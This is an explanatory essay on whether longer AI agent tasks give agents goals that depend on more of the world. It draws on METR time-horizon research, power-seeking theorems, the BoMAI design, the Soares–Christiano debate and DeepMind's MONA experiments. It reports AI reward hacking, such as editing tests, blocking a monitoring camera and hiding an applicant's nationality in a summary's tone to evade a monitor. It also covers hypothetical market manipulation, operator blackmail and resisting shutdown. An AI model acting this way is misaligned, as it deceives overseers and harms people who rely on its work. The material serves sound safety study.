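# Does growth in the length of tasks AI agents complete mean their goals depend on more of the world?

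## Task length, closed tasks and the causal footprint of a goal

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by taking actions such as running code, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Researchers often track these agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the working time a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

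Most of the tasks behind that trend are software problems that an agent can finish alone on one computer. But the success of a lot of human work depends on customers, colleagues, prices or voters. It is therefore disputed whether agents that handle longer tasks will also have goals whose success depends on more of the world.

The dispute bears on arguments about AI risk because an agent has some reason to influence whatever its success depends on. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) points out that an AI that fetches coffee needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, while an AI with broadly-scoped goals would have a use for resources and influence on a much larger scale. Broadly-scoped goals are those that apply to long periods, large scales or unfamiliar situations. If longer tasks bring such goals, that kind of risk grows with task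 length. If they don't, an agent could do a month of engineering with no reason to affect anything beyond its own files.

### Task length, running time and evaluation delay

Task length is the working time a skilled human needs for a task. To measure it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR's statistical model predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

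How long a task takes a skilled human depends on how well that person knows the context. When Kwa and colleagues gave a bug in METR's own code to two people, a maintainer who knew the code fixed it in 5 minutes and an outside contractor took 81 minutes. METR's figures rest mostly on people in the contractor's position, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire roughly two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is one that can't easily be split between people, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

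Task length is different from the time an agent spends running. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. An eight-hour task might take an agent an hour or two. A time horizon of eight hours therefore does not mean that the agent can work unattended for eight hours, although people often read it that way.

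Evaluation delay is the calendar time between an agent's actions and when someone or something judges whether they succeeded. A gardener who plants tulip bulbs in October does half an hour's work and learns in April whether they flower. METR needs about a thousand runs to test one model. These could in theory finish in a day, but testing takes at least one to two weeks because systems break and staff have to check suspicious runs by hand. An agent's score can therefore be revised days after it finishes its work.

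These durations measure the length of tasks, which is different from an agent's planning horizon. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines planning horizon, in *1.5 Agent Design Space*, as how far ahead the agent looks when it decides what to do. A dog that comes when its owner calls is looking a few seconds ahead, and a person who works now for a holiday next year is looking much further.

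### What a goal depends on and what an agent changes

A long evaluation delay is a poor sign that a goal depends on much of the world. Someone who bets in January on July's rainfall has to wait six months, but can do nothing useful in the meantime because they cannot affect the rainfall.

The causal footprint of a goal is the set of things in the world that affect whether the goal is met and that the agent could influence. If someone bets on the weather, for example, the weather decides the bet but is outside the footprint because the bettor can't influence it.

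This definition adapts a formal one from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021), which represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. One point stands for the agent's decision (D) and another for its score, or utility (U). The paper proves that the diagram's structure allows the agent an incentive to control a variable X, as a means to a better score, exactly when a path of arrows runs from D through X to U. The causal footprint is everything that lies on such a path.

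An agent's actual reach consists of the parts of the world that its actions change, whether or not its goal depends on them. Suppose an agent that is short of disk space deletes a colleague's old records. The records are within its actual reach, but they have no effect on its score, so they are not in the footprint. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition, even where every best course of action would produce them. The footprint can also include things that the agent could change but doesn't. A shop's profit depends on the prices of the rival across the street, and the shopkeeper could propose that they both charge more. If the shopkeeper never does, the rival's prices are still in the footprint, even though the shopkeeper has not changed them in that way.

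A large footprint is also not evidence of ambitious intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal account of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. Every outcome an agent intentionally causes for the sake of its goal is therefore inside the footprint. But the agent may not act on most of the footprint, because it lacks the skill, a rule forbids it, or an easier method is good enough.

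### Closed tasks and outcome-judged tasks

A closed task takes place in a bounded environment, and the agent succeeds if its product passes a fixed check. Success in an outcome-judged task depends on a later state of the world, such as a profit, a vote count or a patient's recovery.

Kwa and colleagues used closed tasks. Code in the task environment computes the score, no other agents take part, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. Few tasks require the agent to economise on a scarce resource, and few penalise a single mistake.

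Many tasks fall between these two extremes. One task in the same collection is to turn a small language model into a good chatbot, and another language model then compares its answers with those of rival chatbots. That check is fixed, but it is closer to an opinion than a time measurement is. For a side experiment, METR's maintainers graded bug fixes by hand, as they would grade any contribution to their code, so success depended on a few people's judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, updated METR's measurements. One of its tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), had models design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. A task would be even further along this range if success depended on whether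 other laboratories adopted the evaluation.

### One engineer, two requests

The longest example task that Kwa and colleagues describe takes a person eight hours. It involves a backtester, a program that calculates what a trading strategy would have earned at past prices. The engineer has to make the program about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, without breaking any existing features.

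Now suppose the same engineer gets a second request: make the trading strategy earn more next quarter.

| | Make the backtester 30 times faster | Make the strategy earn more next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| What settles success | A speed test and a check that the program still behaves as before | The profit in the firm's accounts |
| Working time for the engineer | Eight hours | Possibly also eight hours |
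| Evaluation delay | Minutes | About three months |
| Affects the result, and the engineer could influence it | The program's code, other files in the environment, the test itself if nobody protects it | The strategy's rules, the size and timing of orders, prices in thinly traded markets, other traders' reactions, the broker's terms, the risk manager's limits |
| Affects the result, but the engineer cannot influence it | The speed of the chip, the data in the test | Interest rates, company news, new regulations |
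| Does not affect the result | Tomorrow's prices, whether anyone uses the program, whether the strategy makes money | Whether the new code is tidy |

The speed-up job would succeed even if the strategy were terrible, because the firm would still learn its expected losses 30 times sooner.

The footprint of the speed-up job includes the speed test because an agent that can edit the test or fool the timer can score well without making the code faster. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches its runs for it with language models and keyword searches, and human reviewers examine whatever turns up. A closed task has a small footprint only as long as the check is sound and the environment is actually isolated.

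The footprint of the earnings request includes other people. Ngo and colleagues suggest that an AI rewarded for making money on the stock market might gain the most through illegal manipulation. It could mislead other traders by placing orders it means to cancel (spoofing), or slow down an exchange by flooding it with orders (quote stuffing). An honest engineer would do neither and might change only two lines of the strategy. Apart from the trades that follow, the engineer's actual reach would then be smaller than in the speed-up job, where much of the program needs rewriting, but the footprint would still be far larger.

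Both requests involve finance, and they concern the same firm and the same strategy. They differ in how the firm judges the work. Suppose it paid the engineer according to what the revised strategy would have earned on last year's recorded prices. Nobody can change those prices now, so other traders and the risk manager would no longer be part of the footprint, and the earnings request would become a closed task.

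Everitt and colleagues describe a similar change for a system that recommends posts to a user. If its designers reward it for real clicks, it has an incentive to change the user's opinions, since a more emotional user may be easier to predict. Rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts removes that incentive, provided the model predicts what the user would have clicked had their opinions not been altered. In the trading example, recorded prices do not react to new orders as live prices do, so a strategy that scores well on last year's data may earn nothing in live trading. Closing a task shrinks its footprint, but the check may no longer measure what the buyer wanted.

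Length and method of judgment can vary separately, as some everyday cases show:

| | Closed | Outcome-judged |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Add up a restaurant bill | Ask a neighbour to turn the music down |
| Long | Knit a sweater to a pattern | Run a café at a profit for a year |

The request to the neighbour takes ten seconds, but its footprint includes another person's mood. The sweater takes weeks of evenings, with each row building on the one before, yet its footprint hardly extends past the wool and the needles. People may expect length and footprint to increase together because so many of the long projects they know resemble the café.

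### Three links between longer tasks and larger footprints

Whether growth in task length brings goals that depend on more of the world comes down to three links:

1. whether the long tasks that researchers measure reach further into the world than the short ones;
2. whether skill at closed tasks carries over to outcome-judged tasks;
3. which kind of task people will pay agents to do.

In the collection that Kwa and colleagues used, longer tasks do not depend on more of the world than shorter ones, so the trend in task length does not come close to answering the question by itself. This is by design, since the tasks run from one second to 30 hours and code scores every one of them. Longer tasks outside the collection may well be different. In a January 2026 note from METR (2026), one of the method's main authors observes that all of its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long tasks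 that people do require collaboration. The author asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a person's job entirely alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager. METR could not tell from its data, which included no tasks with a back-and-forth between agent and human.

Even if every measured task is closed, practice on them might produce agents that are good at outcome-judged work. Some skills, such as noticing a mistake and trying something else, are plainly useful for both. The reason to doubt that other skills will carry over is how developers train these systems. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is when the evaluation delay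 is long. When METR had models design evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. This suggests that skills may not carry over, but the evidence is limited because the staff were scoring a product, not waiting for a result in the world.

What buyers will pay for matters, because an ability that nobody pays to use has little effect. The trading firm could buy the faster backtester and keep making its own trading decisions, or it could hand an agent the account and pay for profit. METR notes that some tasks, where reliability is critical and the work is hard to verify, need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, far above the 50% used in the usual time horizon. That would favour closed tasks for some time. But a buyer who pays only for profit has less need to inspect the work, so the difficulty of checking it could also push buyers towards paying for results.

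## Formal models of when a longer task gives reason to affect more of the world

Several mathematical models help show when an agent has a reason to affect the world beyond its task. They include quantities that people tend to associate with long tasks, such as the weight an agent gives to distant rewards or the number of sub-goals it can complete in a row, but none includes task length as METR measures it.

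### The path from a decision to a score

The causal footprint rests on the path test of Everitt and colleagues. Under this test, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable X exactly when arrows lead from its decision through X to its utility. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one if its decision would still change its utility when it could do so only through X.

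We can apply the test to the engineer's two requests, assuming each needs eight hours of work. In the diagram for the faster backtester, the path to the score runs through the program's code, then its speed and behaviour. In the diagram for higher earnings, one path runs through the firm's orders, other traders' reactions and prices. Another runs through the risk manager, whom the engineer could persuade to raise a trading limit.

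Neither diagram represents the eight hours. If the backtester were ten times as large and took a month to speed up, its diagram would gain a point for every extra file, so the footprint would grow, but only within the program.

Everitt and colleagues prove their theorem for a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what the agent does in each situation. The theorem can therefore cover a long task, such as a month of work involving thousands of decisions.

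The diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. It would look the same whether the path through the risk manager were worth a few pounds or most of the profit. Whoever draws it also has to know the causal relations already. If the test machine has an internet connection that nobody drew, the real footprint may be larger than the diagram shows.

### What far-sightedness adds

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent's far-sightedness as a number, the discount factor γ. Their model is a Markov decision process with a finite set of states, in which the agent's action in each state determines where it is likely to go next. A reward function assigns each state a reward, and a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value, and with γ = 0.99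 it keeps about 90%.

In the main example, an agent at a junction can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. The room on the right has two inner states, and the agent can stay in either. The room on the left also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them and can visit the other at most every second step.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

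POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the total discounted reward the best policy would earn under R, starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An inner state on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The state on the left where the agent can stay has a power of almost 2/3 when γ is near 0, but only 7/12 when γ is 1. The restriction on the left barely affects a short-sighted agent, because it appears only when the agent tries to stay.

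The theorems concern most reward functions, where "most" refers to a count over all the versions of a reward function made by reshuffling its rewards among the states. Whenever one version makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rewards of matching states produces a version that makes right strictly better. So right is strictly better in at least as many versions as left is. By the same reasoning, either room is strictly better than shutdown in at least as many versions as it is strictly worse.

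This result holds at every discount factor γ, but in this example a far-sighted agent is only somewhat more likely to avoid shutdown than a short-sighted one. When γ is 0, only the next state's reward matters to the agent, so with independent random rewards, left, right and shutdown are each best one time in three. When γ is 1, only the long-run average reward matters, so the agent looks for the best place to settle. Shutdown is one of several such places, and it is best slightly less than one time in four.

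Matching rooms are a demanding condition, so for environments without them Turner and colleagues rely on results for γ = 1. They apply these to Pac-Man, keeping its rules but letting the reward function vary. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), shows that more than half of reshuffled rewards can favour avoiding shutdown. In a small example, at least three-quarters do. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

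This player keeps its options open only inside the maze, however far-sighted it is. It has no reason to stop someone unplugging the machine, because the model has no state in which anyone does. Raising γ gives more weight to later states but doesn't add any. Similarly, in a coding task whose states are versions of some files, a far-sighted agent might keep backups and avoid deletions it can't undo, but this preference for open options wouldn't extend beyond the file system.

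Turner and colleagues also conjecture, more broadly, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. That can happen only if the environment contains other agents and resources to take from them, as a market does. The model must also include whatever the real agent can affect. If the agent can reach its power plug or the person who could pull it, a model that omits them will make the agent seem safer than it is.

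### Trained agents and reshuffled rewards

The main objection to applying these theorems to real systems is that developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values they place on these two acts would turn this person into a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more reshuffled versions that favour crime, without making the person any more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an agent that can learn values from reasonably good training.

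Thorstad also argues against counting states. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that under most reward functions the agent does best by entering it. Either designers have a very easy way to make agents harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. The second conclusion is more plausible. A model with more states also does not necessarily cover more of the world, since a modeller can split one harmless activity into a million states.

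Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a reply that takes training into account. They consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that when the agent meets a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down, it is likely to avoid shutdown. Goals that fit the same training rewards can differ in situations that never came up in training, so good behaviour in training doesn't determine how the agent will behave in new situations.

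This only partly answers the complaint that the original theorems ignore training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the reply still assumes a trained agent acquires some goal consistent with its rewards, and that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. A theorem about learned policies still requires an account of which goals training makes likely, and Thorstad's objection applies to any account that treats the goals consistent with the agent's rewards as interchangeable.

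Other work in decision theory supports a limited version of the original claim. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards leaving less to chance and keeping its current desires. Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is some truth in the idea that power is a useful means to many goals, but that the idea may predict little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He argues that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent's chance of gaining such power depends on what it can do in the world, and making a closed task longer doesn't by itself increase that chance.

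### A sealed room and a month-long episode

Even a far-sighted agent could have no use for power in the outside world if its rewards were final before it could affect that world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical design for such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator walks out, and by then that episode's rewards are final. The diagram therefore has a path from BoMAI's decision to the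 outside world, but none from the outside world back to that episode's rewards.

The operator is part of the world that BoMAI has reason to affect. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, and these need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. It might also try blackmail. Cohen and colleagues consider this less dangerous than it sounds, because the agent needs the operator to carry out any threat, and the operator can choose not to act after leaving.

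The argument also depends on what BoMAI believes about its rewards. If the computer's memory has always stored exactly the number that the operator typed, the agent's experience fits equally well with its reward being the number typed or the number stored. If the agent believes its reward is the stored number, it could make sense to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory. Cohen and colleagues try to steer the agent away from such beliefs by penalising models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode, because a model that follows only the room should need less memory than one that also follows events outside.

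| What the safety argument needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Nothing leaves the room before the episode ends | The agent can affect the outside world while it still has rewards to gain, so outside power may become useful |
| Nobody tampers with the computer | The rewards may no longer be the ones the operator gave, and the proof no longer applies |
| The true world is among those the agent considers possible | The proof no longer shows that its predictions become accurate, so it may go on believing that outside events affect its reward |
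| Models that link reward to the outside world need more memory than an accurate model of the setup | The memory penalty may fail to remove them, and the agent may plan to use the operator outside the room |

The evidence for the assumption about memory is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of test environments used more memory in larger environments. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, after enough experience and with a severe enough penalty. Before then, Cohen and colleagues rely on the informal expectation that the agent will soon learn that opening the door brings no more reward. Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

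BoMAI is still useful as a model of incentives. The episode has a time limit, but the argument doesn't require it to be short. BoMAI could spend a month on a proof and have no more reason to influence anything outside the room than if it had spent a minute. However, the setup doesn't work for tasks judged by their outcomes in the outside world. The operator can reward a research plan for looking promising, but the episode ends before anyone knows whether the plan worked. Process-based feedback makes a similar trade without a sealed room, by rewarding steps that a reviewer approves of instead of outcomes.

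### Planning horizon as a test for regulators

In a later *Science* paper, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because they argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal it. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents.

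The sealed-room example suggests that a long planning horizon isn't enough to give an agent an incentive to affect more of the world. A short horizon isn't always safe either, since an agent that trades for only ten minutes can affect the market throughout that time.

There is still a good reason to pay attention to horizon. An agent benefits from affecting the outside world only if the effects raise its score before it stops counting rewards. Someone paid on this afternoon's sales gains nothing from winning over a supplier whose discount starts next spring, but the same person on a two-year contract could benefit. A longer horizon can therefore give an agent reason to influence more of the world if its environment is open, though it may add nothing if the environment is closed. Almost no commercial agent works in a room like BoMAI's, and an inspector would struggle to check every possible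 leak, so horizon may be a reasonable warning sign even though it is not the source of the danger.

But regulators would need to measure the planning horizon directly, because they can't infer it from task length or running time. *Position* (2025) instead proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously. These may be easier to observe than planning, but regulation based on them would also cover an agent that spends a long time debugging one isolated program.

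### A more accurate model of the same environment

Another argument for linking long tasks with the wider world is that an agent may need to learn a great deal about how the world works to succeed at them, and may then be able to use that knowledge to influence the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that seems to support the claim that long tasks require this knowledge.

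A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent has to complete in order. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is good at such tasks, its choice shows which course is more likely to succeed. The proof uses many such choices to work out the environment's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

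Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who can observe its choices can then recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. Even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it maintains its relative success rate at great depth. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain one, because Richens and colleagues prove that it can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

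They also tested the idea on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from those agents were more accurate. The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence.

The environment had 20 states throughout, and the agents that handled deeper goals learned a better model of those same 20 states. The theorem also assumes a fixed, finite environment that the agent can observe in full. Within that environment, agents with shallow goals can ignore rare events, but deeper goals or higher success rates require an agent to learn more of the unlikely transitions. For a software agent, that might mean learning what happens when a disk fills up or two processes write to the same file, but it wouldn't mean learning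 about the customers.

Depth also differs from task length, because a person might complete ten sub-goals in a minute or spend a year on one. Knowing about something does not make a goal depend on it. For example, an excellent weather model gives someone betting on July's rainfall no influence over it. A better model matters most when the footprint is already large, since it can help an agent find ways to reach its goal that a less capable agent would miss.

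### When length and the mix of tasks change together

These models suggest that length matters mainly when success already depends on the world outside. The author's own illustration, with invented inputs, shows how much the mix of tasks could then affect the average:

mean footprint = (1 − s)c + s·k·L^a

Here s is the share of tasks that are outcome-judged, L is task length relative to the starting length, and a task's footprint is a rough count of separate things such as people, prices or files. For simplicity, a closed task's footprint stays fixed at c. An outcome-judged task's footprint starts at k, and a sets how fast it grows with length. Let c = 5, k = 20 and a = 0.5. Suppose L rises 16-fold, which would take a little over two years if length doubled every seven months. The footprint of an outcome-judged task then grows from 20 to 80.

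| Share of outcome-judged tasks | Mean footprint at the start | Mean footprint after the 16-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 5.75 | 8.75 |
| Stays at 30% | 9.5 | 27.5 |
| Rises from 5% to 30% | 5.75 | 27.5 |

If the share rose from 5% to 30% but length didn't change, the mean would rise only from 5.75 to 9.5. If length grew but the share stayed at 5%, the mean would rise to 8.75. If both grew, it would rise to 27.5, because the formula multiplies the share by the larger footprint.

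The result is sensitive to a, and none of the theorems gives a value for it. If a were 0, longer outcome-judged tasks would depend on no more of the world than shorter ones, and the 16-fold rise in length would have no effect. The tasks that matter most for risk can also have footprints far above the mean. When the mean is 8.75, one task in twenty still has a footprint of 80.

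## The argument that long tasks require persistent goals, and the replies

In the formal models, an agent could work for a month and still have no reason to affect anything beyond its own files. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made an informal argument that seems to conflict with this. He claimed that success at long tasks and behaviour that looks like wanting something are more or less the same thing.

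### Obstacles and a steady target

Soares was thinking of work like large, novel engineering projects. The world is too big and surprising for anyone to foresee everything that could go wrong with such a project. A supplier might go bankrupt, or a part might crack in the cold. An agent that switched to a new target after each setback would never finish. To succeed reliably, an agent has to get around each obstacle and return to the same target.

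Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

He adds that the target may not be the one the developers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good food, warmth and admiring friends, which used to have much the same effect. Birth control showed that wanting these things was different from wanting to pass on genes. An AI might likewise learn a tangle of goals that went along with success in training. It would then treat any attempt by its developers to shut it down as another obstacle to get around.

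The argument assumes an open world because the surprises come from there. When an engineer makes a backtester 30 times faster, the obstacles are things like a memory limit on the graphics chip. An agent that kept returning to that target would want a faster backtester in Soares's sense, but all its obstacles would be inside the machine. To make a trading strategy earn more next quarter, an agent might have to deal with rival traders and a cautious risk manager. Both tasks require persistence, but only the trading task, which is judged by its outcome, requires persistence with other people.

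Shutdown is a possible exception, since stopping the backtester job halfway would keep the program from getting faster, as a bug would. Whether an agent resists shutdown depends on what else it wants. According to a later review of Soares's argument, an agent could also want to act with integrity, and this could outweigh the task when the two conflict.

### What a chess program wants

Soares grants that a chess program shows some of this behaviour, because it steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent plays. One commenter objected that if he flipped over the board or swapped some pieces, the program would do nothing to stop him. If the program doesn't want to win, then long-term planning doesn't require wanting, and if it does, then we can't predict much about how a system will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something.

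The second option seems right for chess, and it shows that a goal can be strong and still depend on very little of the world. A chess program's goal depends on its opponent's replies but not on the table or the opponent's mood, and this is true even in a correspondence game that lasts for years.

### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but he thought Soares overstated the connection with long tasks. In his view, a system that earns high reward across a wide variety of situations is likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes along with it. This tendency would grow with competence in general, so a model very good at a million short tasks could be just as worrying.

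Christiano also asked which tasks AI couldn't do without wanting things. Soares had mentioned writing a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. Christiano replied that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and then plant the hints.

His main objection was that knowing how to get X is different from wanting X. If a system is good at working out which action would produce the most X, and someone asks it about Y instead, it might still steer towards X, or it might apply the same skill to Y. A satnav persistently reorients towards its target, finding a new route after every wrong turn, but it will do the same for any address the driver types in.

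Christiano accused Soares of switching between two senses of "want". In the first sense, language-model agents already want things, because they work around obstacles to do what someone asks, and a new request changes their goal. Arguments about AI risk need the second sense, a want that people can't replace just by making a new request and that might lead the system to undermine their tests.

Defenders of Soares replied with his earlier point that nobody can write out a full plan for a chaotic world in advance. A biologist's next experiment depends on the results of the last one. If each experiment had three possible results, a plan for twenty experiments in a row would need about 3.5 billion branches. A usable plan has to include an instruction like "do some science and digest the results". Something has to carry out that instruction as the results come in, so an adviser that hands over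 a plan and then stops is not enough.

This is convincing but incomplete, because someone could still ask the system for the best next action after every result. Another defender replied that the model, the software around it and the people consulting it would then form a larger system that does have X as a goal. That may be true, but the model could still lack that goal, just as the satnav has no goal of reaching the driver's address. The footprint depends on which of them has the goal. If only the larger system pursues X, people can redirect it by changing the request, but if the model itself has learned to pursue X, its own goal depends on whatever affects X.

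### How training might produce broadly-scoped goals

Ngo and colleagues give several reasons why a trained model might acquire goals of its own that reach far beyond its training. They say a model plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to favoured outcomes. When they wrote, it was an open question how far existing models did this, but they expected it to become much more common.

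Ngo and colleagues think broadly scoped goals are most likely to arise when a model generalises. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. A more advanced model might similarly pursue a goal over longer periods, or by more ambitious methods, than it did in training. They compare this to people, who evolved to seek the approval of those around them and now seek it from strangers across the world.

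Training could also favour a goal without a time limit because "follow instructions" may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". Neither reason requires long tasks. A model trained only on short coding problems could learn to make tests pass wherever it finds them, or to make them pass without leaving its own folder, and both goals would earn the same reward.

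Task length bears more directly on an agent's goals when developers train on long tasks. Ngo and colleagues give the examples of novel scientific research and running large organisations, which allow many possible strategies. They also suggest that because many real tasks require resources, training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring resources. But these tasks are open to the outside world as well as long. Month-long debugging in an isolated environment would reward persistence without giving the agent much practice at raising money or winning people over. The case for expecting broadly-scoped goals is therefore strongest when agents are trained on tasks judged by their outcomes, and weaker when they are trained on the closed tasks that make up most of the measured trend.

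### A six-month aim, rewarded by the hour

Developers might be able to get an agent to work toward a long-term aim without rewarding the long-term result. One participant in the exchange with Soares imagined an agent with a six-month objective whose actions a human reviews an hour at a time. In this example of process-based feedback, the reviewer scores each hour by how useful the work seems for the objective.

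Suppose a librarian wants to double the library's number of visitors in six months, and scores an AI agent on each hour of work toward that goal. In one hour the agent drafts a letter to local schools, and in another it compares opening times. At 40 hours a week, the librarian would give about 1,040 scores. Each score is final before anyone counts the visitors, so the agent can't improve its score for the letter by making sure that the schools reply. The six-month goal is the librarian's, and it affects the agent's work through the scores.

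The agent's actual reach could still be wide, since its letters might change what dozens of schools do. But the footprint of each hour's reward would contain little more than that hour's work and the librarian's opinion of it. The timing of the scores separates the agent's effects from its rewards, which in BoMAI required a sealed room.

The librarian's opinion remains a weak point, as the operator's was for BoMAI. The agent might also learn the wrong lesson from a thousand approvals. The librarian expected every approved action to bring in visitors, so by the reasoning of Ngo and colleagues, a model might come to care about the visitors themselves. Process-based feedback removes the reward for pursuing the six-month result, but the agent might still pursue it.

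### MONA and its three test environments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for the sake of its total discounted reward, now and later. MONA trains it to choose each action for the sake of

reward now + approval now

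where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Any foresight the agent learns from its rewards therefore has to be foresight that the overseer can recognise.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA with the same path test that defines the causal footprint. They prove that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every state and reward from then on. A MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later. It still has reason to manipulate the source of the approval.

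They then built three environments that allowed multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by combining several steps in a way the designers didn't want. Both kinds of agent received the same rewards, but only the ordinary one learned to take later rewards into account.

| Environment | Multi-step reward hack | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but very easy tests | Higher measured reward, worse results on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better results on hidden tests |
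| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hint at the nationality in the summary | A score higher than anyone could get without using nationality | Roughly the best score possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in both boxes | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

In the loan environment, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, so the ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent wrote favourably of her finances. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little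 disposable income.

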